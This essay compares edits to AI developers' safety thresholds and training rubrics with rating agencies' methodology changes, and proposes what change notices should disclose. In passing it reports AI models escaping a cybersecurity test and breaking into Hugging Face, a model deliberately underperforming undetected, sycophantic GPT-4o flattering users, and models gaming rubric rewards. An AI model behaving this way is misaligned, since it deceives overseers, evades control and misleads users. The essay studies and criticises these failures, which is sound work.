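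The first serious argument about what the 2025 text meant came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the protections against a misaligned model that the framework required at that level. If so, OpenAI might also have broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

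OpenAI denied any breach. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these protections for models that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work independently over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability.

This reading partly fits the rule's purpose, because a model that can't pursue a goal for long has less chance to do damage by itself. It is also the kind of interpretation that caused trouble at S&P. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then chose a reading that favoured release. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody applied such a rule here. The reading also depended on OpenAI's own judgement about the model's independence.

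### The Astra model and the unfinished rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, was not involved. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It treated this doubt as sufficient reason to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

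On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the document dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also connected the rewrite to Astra's approach to the threshold.

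OpenAI did not raise the threshold before releasing GPT-6 Astra, so the rewrite did not affect the terms of the release. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the same definition it had quoted in August and cleared it for release under the existing framework. It released the model two days later. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and it does not appear to have published the new text since.

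OpenAI did tighten its practices. It began to monitor every internal use of Astra with tools, isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, and asked for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. The promised text is supposed to unite these changes. Until OpenAI publishes it, they rest on announcements that the company could revise without changing the framework.

It is less clear how much of the delay the threshold caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August measures as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and explains that the framework committed it to a pause at the Critical level. But OpenAI's September account says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face break-in and was meant to secure its training systems. The restrictions specific to Astra followed from the threshold, but the wider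 pause might have happened without one.

OpenAI had the most discretion in the last step, when it decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had some good evidence for this. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can deliberately perform badly without being detected when testers push it to. Whether 91.5 percent is sufficient depends on the standard of assurance required, and AI Lab Watch had criticised the lack of such a standard the year before.

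A dispute also arose over who was left to apply the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and spread the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

### Google DeepMind and the clauses about competitors

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September version added one for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had dropped its persuasion category five months earlier. The two companies made opposite changes concerning much the same danger, so evidence about the danger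 can hardly explain both. Google DeepMind also tightened its rules by extending its safety reviews to large internal uses of models with advanced AI research ability.

All three companies have written competitors into their frameworks, in different ways:

- **OpenAI** may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches conditions: the company must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective.
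- **Google DeepMind** treats some measures as recommendations to the industry, and its adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.
- **Anthropic** promises to delay a model that crosses its AI research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs.

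The reasoning behind these clauses is sound as far as it goes, since one company's restraint protects people less when another sells the same dangerous ability. It also resembles what went wrong at the rating agencies, where staff took a rival's lower requirement as a reason to re-examine their own. Unlike the agencies, the AI companies published these clauses in advance, and OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its own. OpenAI did not cite a rival's model when it cleared Astra.

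Such promises are weak, as a simple case shows. Suppose two companies each promise to keep strong safeguards as long as the other does. If both start with strong safeguards, both can keep them, but if each suspects the other of cutting corners, both can weaken their safeguards without breaking their promises. The outcome depends on what each company can find out about the other and what it does when it can't tell. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the situations in its policy applies. Its promises to delay require clear or strong evidence, so it can proceed when it is uncertain about rivals, although since April its policy has stated that it may pause anyway.

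### Bad drafting or convenient timing

There is a good case that the early thresholds needed to change. They described abilities that no model had and relied on tests that nobody had tried. Anthropic later concluded that its first threshold for models that copy themselves was set at a level that did not call for stronger safeguards. It still finds its AI research threshold "difficult to operationalize" after several attempts. A company that kept a badly placed threshold would spend its effort on harmless models and might miss a dangerous one.

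Drafting errors, though, should make some rules too strict and others too lax. Of the twelve edits in the Anthropic table, five clearly loosened the rules, three clearly tightened them, and four were mixed. This count is crude, because the February 2026 rewrite outweighs several of the other edits combined. The content of the edits is more informative. The tighter edits added oversight or set thresholds for abilities that models did not yet have. The looser ones more often relaxed a requirement that Anthropic had just missed or would soon have to meet.

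The timing of a change can't settle whether it was self-serving, because people tend to discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it, as S&P's analysts perhaps did with their cash-flow model. A better test is whether a company close to a threshold also finds faults when doing so is against its interests. For example, Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. It also declared the AI research threshold met while preparing to sell shares to the public, when it would have been convenient to quietly conclude otherwise. OpenAI called Astra Critical when it could have argued about the word "many".

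The companies deserve credit for these judgements and voluntary practices, but none was an edit to a threshold, and the written criteria have not moved towards caution in the same way. The charge that companies change thresholds when those thresholds constrain them fits the security footnote of May 2025 best and Astra badly. The AI research threshold falls between the two. Anthropic raised it from doing a junior researcher's job to doing the work of its whole research staff and softened the consequences of crossing it, then announced within the year that it had crossed the new threshold. Anthropic explains most of the edits in its changelog, but doesn't state there whether any model released since February would have crossed the old threshold.

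## How the criteria used to train AI models are edited

Training criteria help determine what kind of model a developer produces, whereas a capability threshold applies to a model that exists or is nearly finished. Developers adjust training criteria often. In the first year after OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new training and often many smaller adjustments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

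### From a written principle to a new model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she should spend her savings on opening a café. The developer's written principles call for honest and helpful answers, but they are too general to score an answer with, so an expert or another AI model writes a rubric for this question. In the format used in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each item has a weight and falls into one of four categories: essential, important, optional or pitfall. An essential item might be pointing out that the rent exceeds the expected sales, and an optional one might be brevity.

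The model in training writes several answers, and a grader marks each one on every item. The grader is often another AI model, because human graders are expensive at this scale. A formula then combines the marks into a single number, the reward. The standard formula, as *RAR^2* (2026) presents it, is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / W

Here c is the mark on an item, w is the item's weight, and W is the sum of the positive weights. Finally, the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely, and repeats this over many questions. Some rewards don't come from a rubric. OpenAI, for example, also considers whether users like an answer.

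An edit at any of these points can change the model's behaviour. The table gives an invented edit for each.

| What the developer edits | Example | Likely effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|
| A written principle | "Be honest" becomes "be honest but encouraging" | Rubrics for many kinds of question start to give credit for encouragement |
| A rubric item | "Names the plan's main weakness" becomes "mentions risks" | A vague list of risks earns full marks, so the model stops naming the weakness |
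| A weight | Brevity counts for three points instead of one | The model leaves out some of its explanation |
| The grader | A new grading model gives higher marks to confident answers | The model sounds more certain, even when it is wrong |
| The formula | Missing an essential item cuts the reward to zero | The model covers the essential items and neglects the rest |

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats written principles and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. Principles apply to every question, while a rubric may apply to only one. An edit to a principle can therefore affect the most questions, but it must also pass through the most steps to take effect. If nobody rewrites the rubrics, the new principle may have no effect.

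Editing the formula that combines marks into a score can matter even if every mark stays the same. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual sum of points with a statistical estimate of each answer's quality. A small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of questions than one trained by a standard method.

Criteria can also shift when nobody edits them. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift. "Factual accuracy" means one thing for a model that is usually wrong and another for a model that is usually right, and in some systems the grader itself changes during training. In others, a model rewrites the rubric as training goes on. One such rubric began with "Ensure mathematical accuracy" and ended with the specific answer to a problem. No person approves an edit like that, so there is no obvious moment for a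 change notice. Shan and Shao suggest having the grader re-mark a fixed set of answers from time to time and calculating

drift = 1 − correlation between the new marks and the original ones,

although nobody has yet tested how well this works in practice.

### A worked example of reweighting

In the café case, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer rewards only helpfulness, the candid answer wins. The developer then adds user approval as a second signal, with a weight of 2 beside the existing weight of 3 for helpfulness. The shares are now 0.6 and 0.4, and the rewards are

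candid: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The flattering answer scores higher, even though the weight on helpfulness is still 3. Helpfulness has a smaller share of the total weight because the formula is an average, so adding any signal reduces the share of the existing ones. The two answers tie when helpfulness has a share of 5/7, or about 71 percent. Cutting its share from 100 to 75 percent would have left the candid answer ahead, but a further cut to 70 percent would have put the flattering answer ahead.

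How much the model changes depends on the training method. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the model began by giving the two answers equally often, and β is 0.1. The model would then give the candid answer 88 percent of the time if trained on helpfulness alone, but 31 percent of the time if trained on the new mixture. Real training only approximates this result, but a gap of 0.08 in the reward can be enough to change what most users see.

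### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a failure of this kind on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

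None of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

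OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, S&P used its blended constant for about seven months before senior managers discovered it.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would give more weight to expert testers. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to explain even small updates from then on.

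OpenAI's account of its own mistake is candid for a company, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. It is also unclear how much the new procedures have helped. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI withdrew it after automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that OpenAI was still adjusting GPT-6 in October 2026 to make it less flattering. That notice describes the intended effect in one sentence and doesn't specify which criteria changed.

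OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company produced a sycophantic model without editing them. Similarly, the Aaa standard that Moody's used after 2004 differed from the one it had published. Moody's chose its more lenient limit, while OpenAI appears not to have foreseen the effect of its new mixture of rewards.

### Small rewordings and ignored reversals

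When the grader is an AI model, the wording of a rubric affects the marks in ways that are hard to predict. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for rewordings that preserved a grader's performance on a benchmark but worsened it on other questions. These rewordings cut accuracy on the other questions by up to 9.5 percent for helpfulness and 27.9 percent for harmlessness. Models trained on the resulting judgements acquired the same bias.

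The researchers were searching for harmful rewordings, so an ordinary edit would probably do less harm. But these edits looked like normal improvements to a rubric, and a developer that checked them only against the benchmark would have approved them.

Graders can also react too little to a change in criteria. In an experiment with 1,000 health conversations, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the answer unchanged. A grader that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the grader tested did so in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers from the model Gemma and 32.2 percent for answers from LLaMA. A small AI model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so some of the failures may come from badly written reversals, but it is unlikely that most do. With a grader like this, a developer could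 announce a much stricter rule in good faith, adopt it, and still train almost the same model as before.

To judge an edit to a rubric, the developer has to compare the marks given under the old and new versions, not just the text. It should preferably do this on questions outside the benchmark it used to write the edit.

### The constitution and the Model Spec

Developers now publish some of their principles. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies around the world have begun to describe publicly how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write such a document. The two best-known examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

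Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a new one in January 2026. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), summarised the text and explained the new approach. The constitution has a direct role in training, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for its Claude models. Unlike Anthropic's safety policy, the constitution's web page doesn't open with a version number or date. The constitution covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models. Some specialised models don't fully fit it, and Anthropic decides which those are.

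OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from 2024 and has a more formal revision history. Each version has a date and its own web address. OpenAI keeps an open-source changelog and summarises updates in its release notes:

- In September 2025 it created a top level of rules that no instruction in a conversation can override.
- In October 2025 it added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model.
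- In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17.
- In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises and removed guidance written for older models.
- In October 2026 it reorganised the text around five values and dropped most of the detailed rules on style.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives reasons for the October rewrite and includes a section on what was new and what had been retired. Some descriptions of changes are less precise. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays that the rewrite "adjusts some behavioral defaults", and the August summary ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits". For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) had a separate document made to compare the old and new texts, which few readers will do. He found many small rewordings,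 thought most of them were improvements, and considered the two versions similar in substance.

The date of an edit to the Model Spec also doesn't show when a model changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company usually writes the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Staff from several departments approve the final text, and models may be trained to match it later. When OpenAI published the October version, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

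Developers sometimes change the criteria to match the model's behaviour instead. If training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and corrects either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sensible when the rule was bad, but it also means the company can remove a failure by rewriting the standard, much as Anthropic did in 2024 with safety policy requirements it had not met.

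Developers mostly keep their rubrics, weights and graders private. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as an interface and omits the exact training recipe and many internal policy distinctions from it, because these can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. This is a fair reason, and competitors could also copy a good rubric if it were published. Shan and Shao found that technical reports on several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, mention rubrics or similar criteria in training but often document them only in part.

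OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because they force the company to make any change explicit. This is true of changes to the rules but not of changes to the weights, as the GPT-4o update showed. The Model Spec also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. An outsider would need to see the reward signals to check whether OpenAI keeps this commitment. Likewise, OpenAI removed the style rules in October 2026, but that doesn't mean it stopped training for style, and on the same day it announced GPT-6, a model that flatters users less.

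### Changing the model instead of its grade

A new training criterion changes the model itself, because training automatically adjusts the model to fit it. A new rating methodology changes a bond's grade, but bankers had to choose whether to adapt their mortgage pools to the agency's criteria.

One result is that mistakes in the criteria spread further. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". Under a literal rubric, a vocabulary list for beginners gets high marks even if the user already speaks the language fairly well. In an evaluation, this produces one wrong mark, but in training it teaches the model to follow the literal wording of a request and ignore the context, a habit it may carry into conversations that no rubric covers.

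The effect of an edit is also harder to measure. The SEC could take the deals that S&P had rated with the blended constant, apply the disclosed one, and calculate the difference. A developer can similarly re-mark old answers under a new rubric, but this shows only how the rewards change. To find out how the model changes, the developer has to train two models that differ only in the edit. If several edits are made at once, comparing two models is not enough, because the edits can interact, as the GPT-4o changes seem to have done. Testing every combination of ten edits would require 1,024 models, which is more than any developer will train.

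Although a rating agency can get its old grades back by returning to its old methodology, restoring an old rubric does not change a model that has already learned from the new one. OpenAI could undo its update within a day because it still had the earlier model.

### Training and testing on the same criteria

Developers first used rubrics mainly for evaluation and later adopted them for training, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Many criteria now serve both purposes. OpenAI, for example, trains its models towards the Model Spec and has published test scenarios based on it.

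Some overlap between the criteria used for training and testing is unavoidable, because finding out whether a model follows a principle means testing it against that principle. But when training and testing share the same rubric, grader or source of feedback, the test misses the same problems that the training missed.

In the café example, the model gave the candid answer 88 percent of the time before the developer added user approval to the criteria, and 31 percent afterwards. If the developer tests both models with the new mixture of helpfulness and approval, the average score rises from 0.65 to 0.70, which looks like progress. A test of helpfulness alone would have shown that average helpfulness fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

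*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents a similar pattern in practice. Across the 12,956 rubric items it classified, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and 8.6 percent rewarded them for avoiding faults such as false statements. During training, the share of "include" items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of fault-avoidance items it satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The rubric score rose considerably, but quality judged without the rubric did not rise by a similar amount.

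Edits make the overlap between training and test criteria harder to notice. If a developer changes a criterion in training and in the test at the same time, the new model will tend to beat the old one partly because the old one wasn't trained for the new test. OpenAI acknowledges that this slightly affects its chart of how well successive models comply with the Model Spec, since it measured older models against more recent policies.

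In April 2025, OpenAI ran a user trial of GPT-4o whose measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It had just added the same kind of data to the rewards used to train the model, so the model had been trained to win users' approval. Users in the trial did approve of it, and OpenAI counted this in favour of releasing it.

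## What must be disclosed when criteria change

When OpenAI added user feedback to GPT-4o's rewards in April 2025, it did not have to announce the change, and the AI disclosure rules governments have written since would not clearly require it to. But a credit rating agency that makes a material change to its methodology must publish the change, give a reason and estimate the effect on current ratings. The wording of these duties still leaves an agency several ways to disclose very little.

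### Publishing a change to a rating methodology

The main US duty is in Rule 17g-8(a), which the SEC adopted in 2014. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the rule requires each NRSRO to have procedures "reasonably designed to ensure" certain results. Some of these concern approval by the board, and one concerns notices of errors. The clauses on disclosing changes require procedures for an agency to:

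- publish material changes "promptly" on an easily accessible part of its website, including changes to models and quantitative inputs;
- publish the reason for the changes;
- publish the likelihood that they will alter any current ratings;
- disclose which version of a methodology it used for a particular rating.

The loan constants that S&P averaged in 2010 were quantitative inputs, so under this rule S&P would have found it harder to argue that only an edit to its published criteria counted as a change.

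The other clauses would have helped investors less. An agency doesn't have to disclose who asked for a change or what prompted it, so S&P could have given a true reason, that the old constants applied stress twice, and left out the deals it had lost. S&P also used the blended constant only for new bonds. If the current rule had let it keep doing so, it could have reported that current ratings were unlikely to change. The clause on likelihood does not mention the people most affected, who were about to buy the next bonds.

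The rule does not define "material" or "promptly". It also regulates an agency's procedures, so one late notice may not be a violation if the procedures were sound and the agency normally enforced them.

### The form that accompanies a rating

Rule 17g-7 (*Disclosure requirements*, Code of Federal Regulations) applies to individual ratings. It requires an agency to publish a form with 15 numbered items whenever it issues, changes or reaffirms a rating, with an exception for some foreign bonds. The rule also covers preliminary ratings, so it would have applied to the presale reports in which S&P printed the wrong coverage ratios.

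Several required disclosures would reveal a change of criteria or a motive for one. The agency must identify the version of the methodology it used and its main assumptions, including how far it expects the loans in a pool to default together. It must also disclose whether the issuer paid for the rating and whether the same client bought other services in the past year. Finally, it must list the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved wrong, with examples of the effect. For the Goldman Sachs and Citigroup deal, S&P would almost certainly have had to include the loan constant in that list.

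The version item may not reveal a change in practice. If staff regard a new practice as an interpretation, they have no reason to give the methodology a new version number, so the form will list the old one and still be accurate.

Someone responsible for the rating must also sign a statement that no other business activity influenced it and that it rests solely on the merits of the bond. This statement covers the rating, not the methodology, so an analyst who correctly applied criteria that managers had loosened to win business could sign it in good faith.

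### The European duties

The EU's regulation of credit rating agencies comes closer to warning the people who rely on a rating. Article 8 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) covers any material change to methodologies, models or key assumptions "which could have an impact on a credit rating". Before making such a change, an agency must publish the proposal, with its reasons and implications, and allow a month for comments. Once it makes the change, it must immediately publish the new methodology, a detailed explanation and the date it takes effect.

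The agency must also disclose the "likely scope of credit ratings to be affected", using the same means of communication as it used for the ratings themselves. A fund that receives ratings through a data service should therefore get the warning through that service, without having to check the agency's website. Investors can do more with a specific scope, such as "about 200 bonds backed by hotels", than with a warning that some ratings may change.

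### The duties on AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework". The Act defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

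The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), and it doesn't require the developer to publish the old text or name the models affected. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI had opposed the law, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

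The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the sentence almost word for word and also leaves "material modification" undefined. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that fails to publish a required document, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

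Companies may sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. Under the safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must record "any update" to their framework, material or not, in a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. They must also send the full text to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, within five business days of approving an update. They need only publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove sensitive details from it.

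The table compares these duties. Its last two rows cover kinds of AI criteria that the rules mostly miss.

| Criteria and rule | When a notice is due | What it must contain | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating methodologies, SEC | Promptly, for a material change | The change, the reason, the likelihood that current ratings will change | Who asked for it; results under both versions |
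| Rating methodologies, EU | A month before a material change, and again when the agency makes it | Reasons, implications, likely scope of ratings affected, starting date | Who asked for it |
| Safety frameworks, SB 53 | Within 30 days of a material modification | New text and a justification | Old text; models affected; who asked; results under both versions |
| Safety frameworks, RAISE Act | The same, from January 2027 | The same | The same |
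| Safety frameworks, EU Code | Within five business days of approving any update, to the AI Office | Full text; how and why it changed; version and date | Models affected; who asked; often any public notice |
| Public benchmarks | No duty in any of these texts | Nothing | Everything |
| Training criteria | EU Code only, as part of a report on each model | The model's intended principles, its system prompt and an outline of its training | Rubrics, weights and graders |

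Companies such as Artificial Analysis publish their benchmark changes voluntarily. SB 53 requires a developer that runs a public benchmark as part of its safety framework to report some results, but the benchmark's owner has no duty to disclose changes to the questions.

The Code covers training criteria indirectly. A signatory must update its report on a model if further training materially changes the model's tendencies and undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. OpenAI expected the effects of its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it probably would not have thought this duty applied. Even if it had, it could have described the new training in general terms without disclosing how much weight the thumbs-up signal had.

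### What an AI change notice should contain

An adequate notice would need five things, and past cases show why each is useful.

The disclosure should include both the old and new text so that readers don't have to reconstruct what changed, as Mowshowitz had to do with OpenAI's Model Spec.

The disclosure should give a reason for the change that is specific enough for someone to check, such as "the answer key was wrong on four questions" rather than "to improve clarity."

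Whoever changes the criteria should disclose who asked for the change and when. Before his staff had built the new model, the head of S&P's CDO group already wanted ratings to rise. A proposal from a sales team can still be correct, but readers would know to examine it more closely.

A developer that changes its criteria must disclose which pending models the change affects. This list would be short, since a developer has few models, while a rating agency may have to consider thousands of bonds. In such a notice, Anthropic could have connected its narrower security standard of May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

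**Results under both versions** are the most useful item to disclose. Described only in words, S&P's blended constant might have looked like a technical detail. Results under both versions would have shown the AAA requirement on the Goldman Sachs and Citigroup deal falling from 20.5 to 14.5 percent.

The following invented notice contains all five. An AI company uses 80 tasks to test whether its models can break into computer networks. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a model scores 50 percent. The company removes 20 of the tasks because their solutions have leaked.

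| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | "80 tasks. Stronger safeguards apply at 50 percent or more." |
| New text | "60 tasks. Stronger safeguards apply at 50 percent or more." |
| Reason | Solutions to 20 tasks appeared online in March, so models may have memorised them |
| Who asked, and when | The team preparing Model B for release, four days after it saw the model's score |
| Pending models | Model B, due for release in two weeks |
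| Results for Model A, trained before March | Old test: 24 of 80, or 30 percent. New test: 12 of 60, or 20 percent |
| Results for Model B, trained after March | Old test: 42 of 80, or 52.5 percent. New test: 26 of 60, or 43.3 percent |
| Consequence | Model B no longer needs stronger safeguards |

The stated reason is good, since a test with leaked answers overstates what a model can do. The results are better evidence than the timing, which is suspicious but proves little. By subtraction, Model A solved 12 of the 20 removed tasks, or 60 percent, although it could not have seen the leaked solutions, and only 20 percent of the others. The removed tasks were therefore much easier, so the company made the threshold more lenient by dropping them without lowering the 50 percent line.

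Model B solved 16 of the 20 removed tasks, four more than Model A. Its gain was 20 percentage points on these tasks and 23 points on the tasks that did not leak. If Model B had memorised many solutions, its gain should have been larger on the leaked tasks. Twenty tasks are too few to show whether it did, but a reader could reasonably ask the company to replace them with new ones of similar difficulty before it releases Model B. SB 53 requires the company to disclose only the new text and the justification, which would have given the reader no grounds for asking.

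Even under the new test, the result is close. If the 60 tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, the standard error of Model B's score is

√(0.433 × 0.567 / 60) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 percentage points. The score is only about one standard error below the line, so a different 60 tasks might well have put it above.

A notice for training criteria would have to give different results, because nobody can re-mark a model as they would an answer. The developer could show how the rewards for a fixed set of answers changed, and compare the old and new models on tests it did not use in training. One notice could cover all the edits in a release, since the developer releases them together and often can't separate their effects. For GPT-4o, such a notice might have disclosed what share of the reward now came from user approval, and that no test for sycophancy existed.

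### Gaming and dangerous tests

Publishing detailed criteria lets the people being judged aim for the grade and neglect what it stands for. Banks did this with mortgage pools, and AI developers can do it with benchmarks by training on the questions or on many similar ones.

This objection is strong for the questions in a public benchmark but weak for a company's own danger thresholds. The company already knows its thresholds, so publishing them gives it no new way to cheat. However, later models may train on published descriptions of a test and learn to recognise it. The Code of Practice lists a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of risk.

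A company can usually solve this by publishing the rule and the results but not the questions. In the invented notice, a reader can find the flaw in the company's reasoning without seeing any of the 80 tasks. The company can also release the old tasks once it has stopped using them. Rating agencies can already delay disclosure under Rule 17g-7, which lets them wait 12 months before adding a rating to their free public history if the issuer paid for it, and 24 months if someone else did. The longer delay presumably protects agencies that sell their ratings to subscribers.

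Some tests are too hazardous to publish, even after a delay. Questions about making a virus more contagious might teach someone how to do it, and a precise account of where a model fails could show an attacker which inputs to use. The company can instead file the full text confidentially with a regulator and publish a notice with the dangerous parts removed.

The AI rules already contain similar arrangements. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the Act exempts these summaries from public records requests. But California does not use this channel for framework changes. A developer may redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it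 removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The section on redactions does not require it to send that text to the state or get approval for the redactions. "Trade secrets" is a broad ground, and a company might use it to remove the comparison of results that would reflect badly on an edit.

Delayed release and confidential filing both depend on the company keeping an unaltered copy of the withheld text. The company could prove it has done so by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, on the day of the edit. If it later produced a different text, the code would not match.

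### Which changes are material

An edit's effect on results is a better measure of materiality than its length, but the effect is harder to define than it seems.

For AI evaluations, a material change might be any change that could alter the result or the required safeguards for a model that exists, is in training, or is likely within the next year. A narrower definition, limited to changes that alter the outcome for any model the company has already tested, would cover the removal of the 20 tasks but miss edits to thresholds that no model has reached yet, such as Anthropic's July 2026 edit to its AI research threshold. Such edits matter because they could affect future models. The EU's phrase for rating agencies, a change that "could have an impact", is broad enough to include them.

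A series of small edits can also add up to a material change. If a change counts as material when it moves a score by two points, five edits that each lower the score by 1.5 points would not qualify, although together they lower it by 7.5. A company should therefore compare each new version with the last one for which it published a full notice, not with the version just before it.

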